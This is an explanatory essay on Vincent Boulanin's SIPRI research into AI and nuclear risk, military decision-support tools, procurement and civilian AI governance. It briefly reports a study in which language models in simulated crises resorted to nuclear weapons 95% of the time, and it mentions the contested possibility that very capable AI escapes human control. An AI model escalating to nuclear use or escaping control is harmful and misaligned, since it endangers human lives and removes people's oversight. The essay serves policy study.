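A government might respond to a rival's advances in AI by joining the race and putting poorly tested AI into service. It might build more nuclear weapons, as Russian experts had discussed when the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy. China or India might give up its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A government might also keep its weapons at higher alert, which would leave less time to think in a crisis. At the time, only Russia and the United States had weapons they could launch within minutes. A government might also automate retaliation.

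Workshop participants thought that worry about AI alone was unlikely to make a state raise its alert level unless relations were already very bad. They also doubted that any major nuclear power would fully automate its launch decisions, though the paper notes that no agreement forbids it and that North Korea might be tempted.

Some later events partly fit this account. In a 2025 SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer note that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Ukraine has hit Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar with drones, some of them AI-enabled. The two researchers also think that China is enlarging its arsenal partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons. But Russia was responding to actual drone attacks, and much of what worries China is not AI, so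 neither case establishes that fear of a rival's AI is enough to make a nuclear power change its policy.

### Three routes to nuclear use

The authors also asked how AI might turn a crisis or a conventional war into a nuclear one. They sorted the possibilities by intention.

**Accidental escalation** starts with an action nobody planned. If both sides use AI to process information faster, the fighting speeds up and commanders lose the extra time AI was supposed to give them. They then depend more on their machines, which raises the familiar problems of human supervision: too much trust (automation bias), too little trust, and trouble taking over in time. Boulanin and his co-authors blame too little trust for the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

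Participants in Stockholm and New York debated the risk of a modern Petrov incident, in which a warning system built with machine learning reports an attack that isn't happening. Some feared that the system's better record would discourage operators from checking it. A Russian expert replied that false alarms happen all the time and that states with weapons on alert do not launch based on a warning from one system alone. Others answered that a poor or frightened state, such as North Korea, might skip such precautions. But North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had no early-warning systems or weapons deployed for immediate use, so a false alarm there seemed dangerous only in a deep crisis or a war.

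How much people over-trust a machine may depend on what they know about AI. In an experiment published in 2024, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a military setting, with advice from a decision aid. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the aid. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the experiment doesn't show how often a trained officer would defer to a computer. The results support the case for thorough training and suggest that a brief introduction to AI could do harm.

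**Inadvertent escalation** happens when one side misreads the other's deliberate act. One participant imagined an American ally losing control of an unarmed underwater surveillance drone and telling nobody. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown object that might be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo, and Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. American sensors detect this, and the United States does the same.

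The participants took this seriously for Russia and the United States, because their weapons are on alert and underwater objects are hard to identify. They found it less plausible elsewhere. India and Pakistan had bombed each other's territory in February 2019 without any reported change in nuclear alert. Drones can even reduce tensions, since no crew is at risk. For example, China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it within about a week.

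Deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, could also mislead a government. In one scenario, fake videos convince the American public that chemical weapons have killed US soldiers in Syria, and further fakes suggest that American nuclear forces have gone on high alert. Participants thought this possible but difficult, and expected intelligence agencies to expose the fakes eventually. Some Indian and Pakistani participants were less confident, because only one government has to believe the story. Convincing video has become much easier to make since 2020, as commercial tools now produce it cheaply, but a forger would still have to fool people who have other sources of information.

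**Deliberate escalation** means a government chooses to use nuclear weapons. It might strike first because software predicts that an enemy is preparing an attack. A Russian participant objected that nobody could train such software properly. There has been no nuclear attack since 1945, so engineers would have to use war games, which are simpler than reality and reflect their designers' assumptions. Participants doubted that any leader would start a nuclear war based on such a prediction alone.

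The shortage of data remains a problem. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that it pushes developers towards large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which barely figured in the debate in 2020. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The article still argues that fear of an AI launching the missiles distracts from more likely dangers. The study's finding matters most for Boulanin's question if such models advise a president's advisers.

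Several participants found another route to deliberate nuclear use more credible. A state that is losing a conventional war, or expects to, might use nuclear weapons because it has no other effective option. AI might contribute to its enemy's advantage, but aircraft, missiles and money would too.

These doubts led Boulanin and colleagues to conclude that AI alone was unlikely to trigger a nuclear war, and that political tension, poor communication and misread signals would matter at least as much. The conclusion is sensible but modest, since wars rarely have a single cause. Governments need to know how much AI adds to the danger in a crisis that is already serious, and the workshops could not provide an estimate.

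In his comment on publication, in SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Boulanin said the question about states' adoption of recent AI for nuclear purposes was "not if, but when, how and by whom".

### What the authors would do about it

They recommend four kinds of measure, which states could take in any order:

1. Make sure that officials and experts in different countries understand the risks and use the same vocabulary.
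2. Be more open about AI, for example by publishing military AI policies and explaining how people control its use in early warning.
3. Work together on shared problems, such as how to test machine-learning systems.
4. Agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces.

Some of the limits are practical steps that a state could take alone, without trusting other states. It could keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the only link. It could also use several types of sensor, and train the recognition software for each on different data so that the programs are less likely to all make the same mistake. Trained analysts would check the results. The authors would also welcome a promise by every nuclear power not to use nuclear weapons first, but they did not expect it to happen, and some Russian and American participants disagreed with the idea.

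Their boldest idea is an international ban on fully automated nuclear command and control, meaning systems that could order a launch without a person. Everyone at the workshops disliked such systems, on moral grounds and because of the risk of accidents. A ban would also leave states free to use AI for everything else. But to verify it, inspectors would have to read the code of a rival's command system, and no nuclear power is likely to let them. Boulanin and his co-authors suggest that states could accept a ban without verification, as they did in the 1972 convention on biological weapons.

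A doomsday machine deters nobody if it is secret, but the Soviet Union still kept Perimetr secret until the end of the Cold War. States might therefore cheat even if a secret system gives them no deterrent.

### The case for a dead hand

Not everyone wants a ban. In a 2019 article called *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They argued that an AI system with responses decided in advance could still retaliate, and that an enemy who knew this would not attack.

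The shortage of time to respond is a real problem, and people who insist on human control have to address it. Boulanin and colleagues, who cite the article as a notable exception to expert opinion, reply that machine-learning software is too unpredictable for this job. They add that older rule-based software would be enough to automate command further, and that a failure could be catastrophic. The worst case is a false alarm, because a system built to respond faster than a president can think leaves nobody time to doubt the warning, as Petrov did when he decided that an attack with five missiles made no sense.

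States also have safer ways to gain time. A state whose submarines will survive an attack doesn't need to retaliate within minutes. Leaders who worry that they will be killed can pass their authority to other people in advance. British prime ministers do this with sealed letters to submarine commanders.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the statement took more than a year to negotiate, and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, more than 60 countries had endorsed a non-binding document that called for human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions. SIPRI reports that France, Pakistan, Britain and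 the United States endorsed it, but China did not.

Together these commitments cover five of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Russia, India, Israel and North Korea. In 2025 most members of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but several nuclear powers opposed it.

Even the states that have made the promise have not defined it. Su and colleagues found broad agreement that people should control nuclear decisions, but no clear account of which actions this covers. A president may give the order personally after software has chosen what to put on the screen, ranked the threats and drafted the options. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue in their SIPRI paper that the main danger of decision-support systems, which analyse data and advise commanders, is that people remain in the process but lose the conditions they need to exercise judgement.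 A promise about the final order does not prevent this, though the safeguards of 2020, with their separate sensors and human analysts, come closer to doing so.

Boulanin's colleagues wrote both of these 2025 papers, and he commented on drafts of the one by Su and her co-authors. He has returned to the subject himself in a 2024 handbook chapter on AI in military decisions and in two interviews for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. One interview, *Vincent Boulanin on the Dangers of AI in Nuclear Weapons Systems*, covers topics including submarine tracking and how AI might reduce nuclear risk. The institute lists the other interview's topics as automation bias, the need for a human in the loop and the information a launch decision requires.

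Diplomacy has since moved on to AI accidents more broadly. Before Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposed that they reaffirm the 2024 statement and discuss how to handle AI errors in a crisis. At their next summit, in Washington on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments still agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), by Saalman and Fei Su, describes the summit as a marked change from earlier meetings, with trade officials and technology executives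 much more involved. A follow-up dialogue was due by November.

A channel of this kind could help with misunderstandings like those in Boulanin's workshop scenarios, because one side could call the other and explain that a drone had gone astray. It would not have helped in the Murmansk scenario, because Russia is not part of the arrangement and the Americans did not know about the lost drone either.

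## How does he think military and civilian AI should be governed?

Boulanin thinks rules that cover only autonomous weapons would leave out much of how AI is used in war. He wants armed forces to build the law into all the software they use in operations, starting when they order it. For civilian AI, he relies mainly on "responsible innovation", in which researchers and companies anticipate and reduce a technology's harms while they develop it.

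### Software that never fires

In *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues (2020) pointed out that military AI includes tools other than autonomous weapons. Boulanin wrote alone about this wider subject in *Regulating military AI will be difficult. Here's a way forward*, a 2021 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and in his 2024 handbook chapter on AI in military decisions.

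The wider scope matters mainly because of decision-support systems. Commanders want these systems because they have to combine a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions, as CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* explains. The software only gives advice, but that advice can strongly influence who gets killed.

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used there. One, the Gospel, lists buildings to attack. Another, Lavender, rates people by their suspected ties to Palestinian armed groups. Neither is an autonomous weapon, because people approve the strikes and other equipment carries them out.

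The effect comes partly from volume. According to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research group, the Gospel produced up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts used to find about 50 a year. If one proposal in ten were wrong in both cases, reviewers would have to catch five mistakes a year from the analysts and up to ten a day from the software. They would need far more time or staff to keep up. Yet +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds approving a strike, although they knew that Lavender misidentified people.

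The 20-second figure rests on what officers told one publication. GRIP's researchers concede that the destruction might have been the same without AI, given the scale of Israel's retaliation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, makes the narrower claim that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy. An army could use the same software to check its targets more carefully, and people decide how much oversight to apply, as Fortune (2024) noted.

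In SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2026, Boulanin and Netta Goussac say that Israel relied extensively on AI to plan and conduct its operations in Gaza. They also mention Ukraine's drones and the loitering weapons Azerbaijan used in 2020. But they say a lack of precise information makes it hard to judge what difference AI made in these wars, and they don't assess whether any of these uses was lawful.

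They identify a legal gap that affects such tools. Article 36 reviews apply to new "weapons, means or methods of warfare", but it is unclear which military software this covers or when an updated program counts as new. A program that proposes thousands of targets might therefore get less legal scrutiny than the bombs used to strike them.

Widening the subject to "military AI" has a drawback. In 2017 Boulanin advised diplomats to drop "autonomous weapons" as a general category because it lumped together very different machines, and "military AI" lumps together even more. Goussac and Boulanin partly deal with this by limiting their report to AI used in operations, such as intelligence, command, weapons and cyberwarfare. They leave out logistics, health services and personnel management, which mostly don't raise the same legal problems.

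### When may an officer rely on a program?

In 2023, Boulanin and Dustin Lewis, an international lawyer, proposed an approach they called "responsible reliance". They argued that the person operating an AI tool, who had been the focus of most of the policy debate, depends on many others. In their view, a state must make it possible for everyone involved to rely responsibly on at least three things: the technical side of the tool, the conduct of the other people who develop and use it, and the state's own policies and procedures.

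An officer might receive a proposal from an AI tool to bomb a building without being able to inspect the code or data behind it. To trust the tool, she needs to know what it measures, how often it is wrong in similar cities, and what it can't detect. She also has to trust that an analyst checked the phone records it used and that an engineer tested last week's update. She needs to know that lawyers have reviewed the tool, that she has time to check the proposal, and that her superiors will accept a refusal. If she has none of this, her approval adds very little protection.

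On this account, giving officers more than 20 seconds would not be enough, because an officer who knows nothing about the program's errors could look at its proposal for an hour and be no closer to a sound decision.

But the idea doesn't specify how good the grounds for trust must be, so an army could hold a one-day training course and declare that its officers rely on the software responsibly. Boulanin and Lewis offered the idea as a basis for specific requirements and prohibitions, which still have to be written.

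### Could the European Union lead?

In the 2020 paper, funded by the German foreign ministry, Boulanin and colleagues concluded that the EU could set an example and would benefit from doing so, but that the process would be difficult.

One reason to try was that the United States and China were shaping how armies everywhere thought about AI, and proposals from a few European states had not been enough to influence the two countries. If they adopted practices that Europeans found unacceptable, the EU might come under pressure to give up its demand for human control. Another reason was that no member state could match American or Chinese spending alone, so Europeans would have to develop weapons together, as France, Germany and Spain were doing with a new combat aircraft system. That would be difficult if they disagreed about what the software should be allowed to do.

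The main obstacle was that member states largely control defence. Only three of them had a strategy for military AI, and only France had published its own. Boulanin and colleagues therefore proposed expert talks on legal compliance, ethics and technical safety. The experts could adapt the guidelines for trustworthy civilian AI that the European Commission had already commissioned. The EU could also attach conditions to its research money. The European Parliament had already insisted that the European Defence Fund not pay for lethal autonomous weapons.

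Six years later, the EU has led on civilian AI but not on military AI. Finabel (2026), a European centre for cooperation between armies, finds no binding legislation on AI in conflict in the EU or internationally. As Santopinto explains in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons*, the EU still formally has no competence in the field. Some researchers continue to make the case. Romansky (2025), who coordinates the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, argues that the structured approach of the EU's AI Act could help break the deadlock in global talks.

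### What states have agreed to

The broadest talks on military AI take place at the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Boulanin has taken part as an expert, and he chaired a session on AI in nuclear forces at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, according to SIPRI (2023). The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission (GC REAIM) at that summit, and the commission published its guidance, *Responsible by Design*, in 2025.

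None of the summit documents is legally binding. The "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 Seoul summit contains the call for human control over nuclear decisions. Thirty countries, including China, sent a government representative to the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, according to johansen.se's *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI*. The United States organised a separate Political Declaration in 2023. By April 2024, more than 50 countries had signed it, but Israel, Russia and China had not, Fortune reported.

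The United Nations has moved slowly too. In 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI from states, companies and others. On 30 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution that sets up structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), by Boulanin's colleagues Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, says states have not yet agreed on what those talks should produce.

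Governments rely on existing law and non-binding declarations because they don't want to ban tools that might be useful or reveal secret ones, according to War on the Rocks. Goussac and Boulanin compared the declarations and found that they repeatedly call for reducing harmful bias, making systems understandable and reliable, giving each system a well-defined use, and keeping people responsible. But a promise to make software reliable means little until someone decides how to test for reliability.

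### Writing the law into a contract

Goussac and Boulanin want states to do much of this when they buy the software. By the time soldiers receive a program, its designers have decided what it shows the user, how far people can trace its reasoning and how easily they can intervene. Changing these features later may be difficult and expensive.

They derive three duties for the buyer from the law and the declarations. It must ask whether it needs AI for the task at all, be able to test the supplier's claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. For a program that flags buildings as possible targets, their advice might work out like this:

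| Stage | What the army could demand | What this serves |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | A maximum rate of mistaking civilian buildings for military ones, in the kind of city where the army expects to fight | Distinguishing civilian from military targets |
| Signing the contract | Records of how the supplier built and tested the program, and notice of every update | Legal review, and tracing responsibility afterwards |
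| Testing | A trial on images the supplier has never seen, run by the army or an outside laboratory | Knowing in advance how the program behaves |
| Updating | New tests, and a new legal assessment if the change is significant | Keeping the earlier checks valid |

A contract, unlike a declaration, lets the army refuse to accept or pay for a product that fails the test. The state keeps its legal duties, but it obtains the evidence it needs to meet them. Companies also benefit, because they learn the requirements before they start building. Goussac and Boulanin therefore recommend that states publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates, and compare their methods with one another.

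The hardest part is deciding what error rate to accept, because the law doesn't specify how often an army may mistake a home for a command post. A low average error rate is little evidence that a particular building has been identified correctly, and tests of machine learning systems provide only partial evidence of how they will perform. Contract requirements can keep out a bad program without establishing that a given strike is lawful.

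Speed is working against careful buying. The American F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s until 2011 to go from concept to first delivery, while AI companies measure their product cycles in weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin looked at three countries that are trying to close this gap:

- **Ukraine** lets military units buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. Each is reportedly supposed to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details are public, and the digital ministry has said it does not intend to regulate AI in defence.
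- **The United States** launched an initiative called Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Its defence department has detailed ethical principles, but Goussac and Boulanin could not establish how it applies them on such a short timetable.
- **The United Kingdom** aims to deliver digital programmes within three years. In November 2025 it began a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which tests models from different suppliers against the defence ministry's own standards.

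The British pilot comes closest to what the authors recommend, because the buyer sets the test. But they generally found it hard to establish how states carry out their promises when buying AI. Their approach also depends on a buyer that wants restraint. Rules on use are still needed, because an army could buy a well-tested program and then approve its proposals in 20 seconds.

Boulanin's programme continued this work in September 2026 with a closed meeting of officials, companies, academics and the Red Cross on how to include the law of war in the design of military AI. SIPRI (2026) says the project will produce recommendations for states.

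### The risks from civilian AI

Boulanin proposes responsible innovation in response to two worries from 2016: that controls on research could damage innovation, and that armed groups could arm commercial robots. Under this approach, the people who develop the technology are responsible for identifying its dangers.

He set out the approach with Jules Palayer and Charles Ovink in SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, published in November 2025. The EU funded the project, which SIPRI ran with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The three held dozens of meetings with experts, companies, professors and students between 2022 and 2025. They group the risks by how the harm comes about.

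Misuse is the deliberate use of AI in a harmful way its makers didn't intend. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording seemed to show a pro-European candidate discussing how to rig the vote. He lost, though people dispute whether the recording decided the result. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threats. The drone maker DJI opposes any military use of its products, but armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

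Accidents can happen both when AI fails and when it works as designed. Chatbots' errors may gradually fill the internet with false information, which makes it harder for a government to calm the public in a crisis. The authors also include the possibility, which they describe as highly contested, that very capable AI could escape human control. Some experts they cite, including the AI scientist Yann LeCun, expected progress to slow for lack of data, computing power or better methods. Progress has not slowed in the year since, which weakens that reason for dismissing the danger.

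Structural risks come from the spread of AI through society. Countries with the best AI might pull ahead militarily, and people who rely on AI to think for them might lose the ability to judge its advice. Mining and data centres could cause conflict over land and water. Publishing models openly helps weaker countries catch up, but it also helps people who want to misuse the models. Restricting access creates resentment, as American limits on chip exports to China have done.

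The authors asked experts to rate their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. The experts were most worried about political misuse, ahead of cyberattacks and physical harm. The ratings reflect the fears of a selected group, not how likely the harms are. The authors noticed that experts tend to give more weight to dangers close to their own work.

### What responsible innovation asks people to do

Boulanin and his co-authors argue that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on responsible innovation as a remedy. Their recommendations differ for researchers, companies and governments.

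A robotics researcher who invents a way to steer a swarm of drones might post the code online, where any army or armed group could copy it. She could instead consult her university's ethics board, publish the general method without the most dangerous details, or release a less capable version. The researchers behind a well-known experiment on using AI to design toxic molecules left out details in this way. Few universities teach students to think about such choices, and publishing quickly helps academics' careers. Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer wrote a handbook in 2025 with exercises that professors can use in technical classes.

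Large AI companies already test whether their models could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They use questions written by specialists and employ "red teams", who try to get harmful answers out of a model. They then add filters, restrict who may use the model and watch for abuse. Boston Dynamics has developed ways to detect whether someone has mounted a weapon on its robot dogs. Boulanin and his co-authors want companies to publish more about their methods and let vetted outsiders test what their models can do without the safety restrictions. Small companies told them they lacked the staff for all this and wanted simple checklists.

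Governments could pay for teaching, help small companies and build public laboratories that test AI independently. The authors also call for new tests and safeguards for agentic AI, meaning systems that act for long periods without direct human guidance. A test of a model's answers to questions can't show everything the model might do over hours of independent work. This recommendation is more urgent than it was in 2025 because agents are now in wide use.

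### Dangers that fall between treaties

*Bio Plus X*, a 2019 SIPRI report Boulanin wrote with Kolja Brockmann and Sibylle Bauer, had already covered one gap in the rules. It examined how combining AI, robotics and 3D printing with biology could make biological weapons easier to develop or produce. The Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons, but the software and machines that might help someone make them also have many peaceful uses and fall under other areas of regulation.

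The 2025 report describes the same problem for AI. Different UN bodies and treaties deal with biological, chemical and conventional weapons, and none covers the whole subject. Talks on military AI leave out civilian products, while negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact largely excluded the use of civilian AI as a weapon because military matters were outside their remit. Governments are similarly divided, with economics ministries promoting AI and other ministries worrying about its misuse. The report suggests a joint working group across the weapons treaties, which could start without a new treaty or agency.

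Experts disagree about how much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons. AI researchers tend to worry that models give more people the knowledge to make them. Biosecurity experts more often reply that making a weapon also takes money, practical skill and intent, and that states with past weapons programmes found them neither easy nor cheap to make. Both groups could be right, since a model might help a trained team far more than a lone beginner.

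### Can voluntary practice work?

Companies can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive, and the 2025 report gives plenty of evidence that they do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, rivals reportedly rushed to release their own products, and many of OpenAI's safety staff left over how careful the company was being. In 2025 the new American administration revoked its predecessor's order on AI safety, and around the same time Meta and YouTube loosened some of their restrictions.

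Boulanin and his co-authors call AI safety a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if all companies are careful but each company gains by being first. So they argue that self-governance will not be enough and that governments need to coordinate minimum standards. They still see a use for voluntary measures, because methods for testing AI are so new that lawmakers may not yet know what to require. Practices that companies try out now could become legal duties later.

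That is a good reply, but the recommendations don't reflect it. The authors say minimum standards are necessary, then ask states to support education, testing and small businesses without asking them to make any particular safeguard compulsory. They are also too quick to treat European rules as voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

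A second objection is that companies can use governments' need for their technical knowledge to get the rules they want. Blanchard and Bruun warn in their SIPRI essay that states may keep the formal right to decide but depend on industry for what they know. The US Army has already given senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir roles in a new innovation corps, according to the Belfer Center. Goussac and Boulanin see the same danger in procurement, where closer cooperation could let suppliers decide what the army thinks it needs.

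Governments' main safeguard is independent expertise, either their own or from outside evaluators they trust. This would help, but it is expensive, and the companies compete for the same specialists. Boulanin's own research also depends on the companies, though to a lesser degree. An industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, was an important source for the 2025 report, and company representatives told the authors in a closed meeting that they preferred to share details of their safety tests only with each other and with government agencies. The authors could therefore describe what the companies say they do, but outsiders still have few ways to check how well it works.
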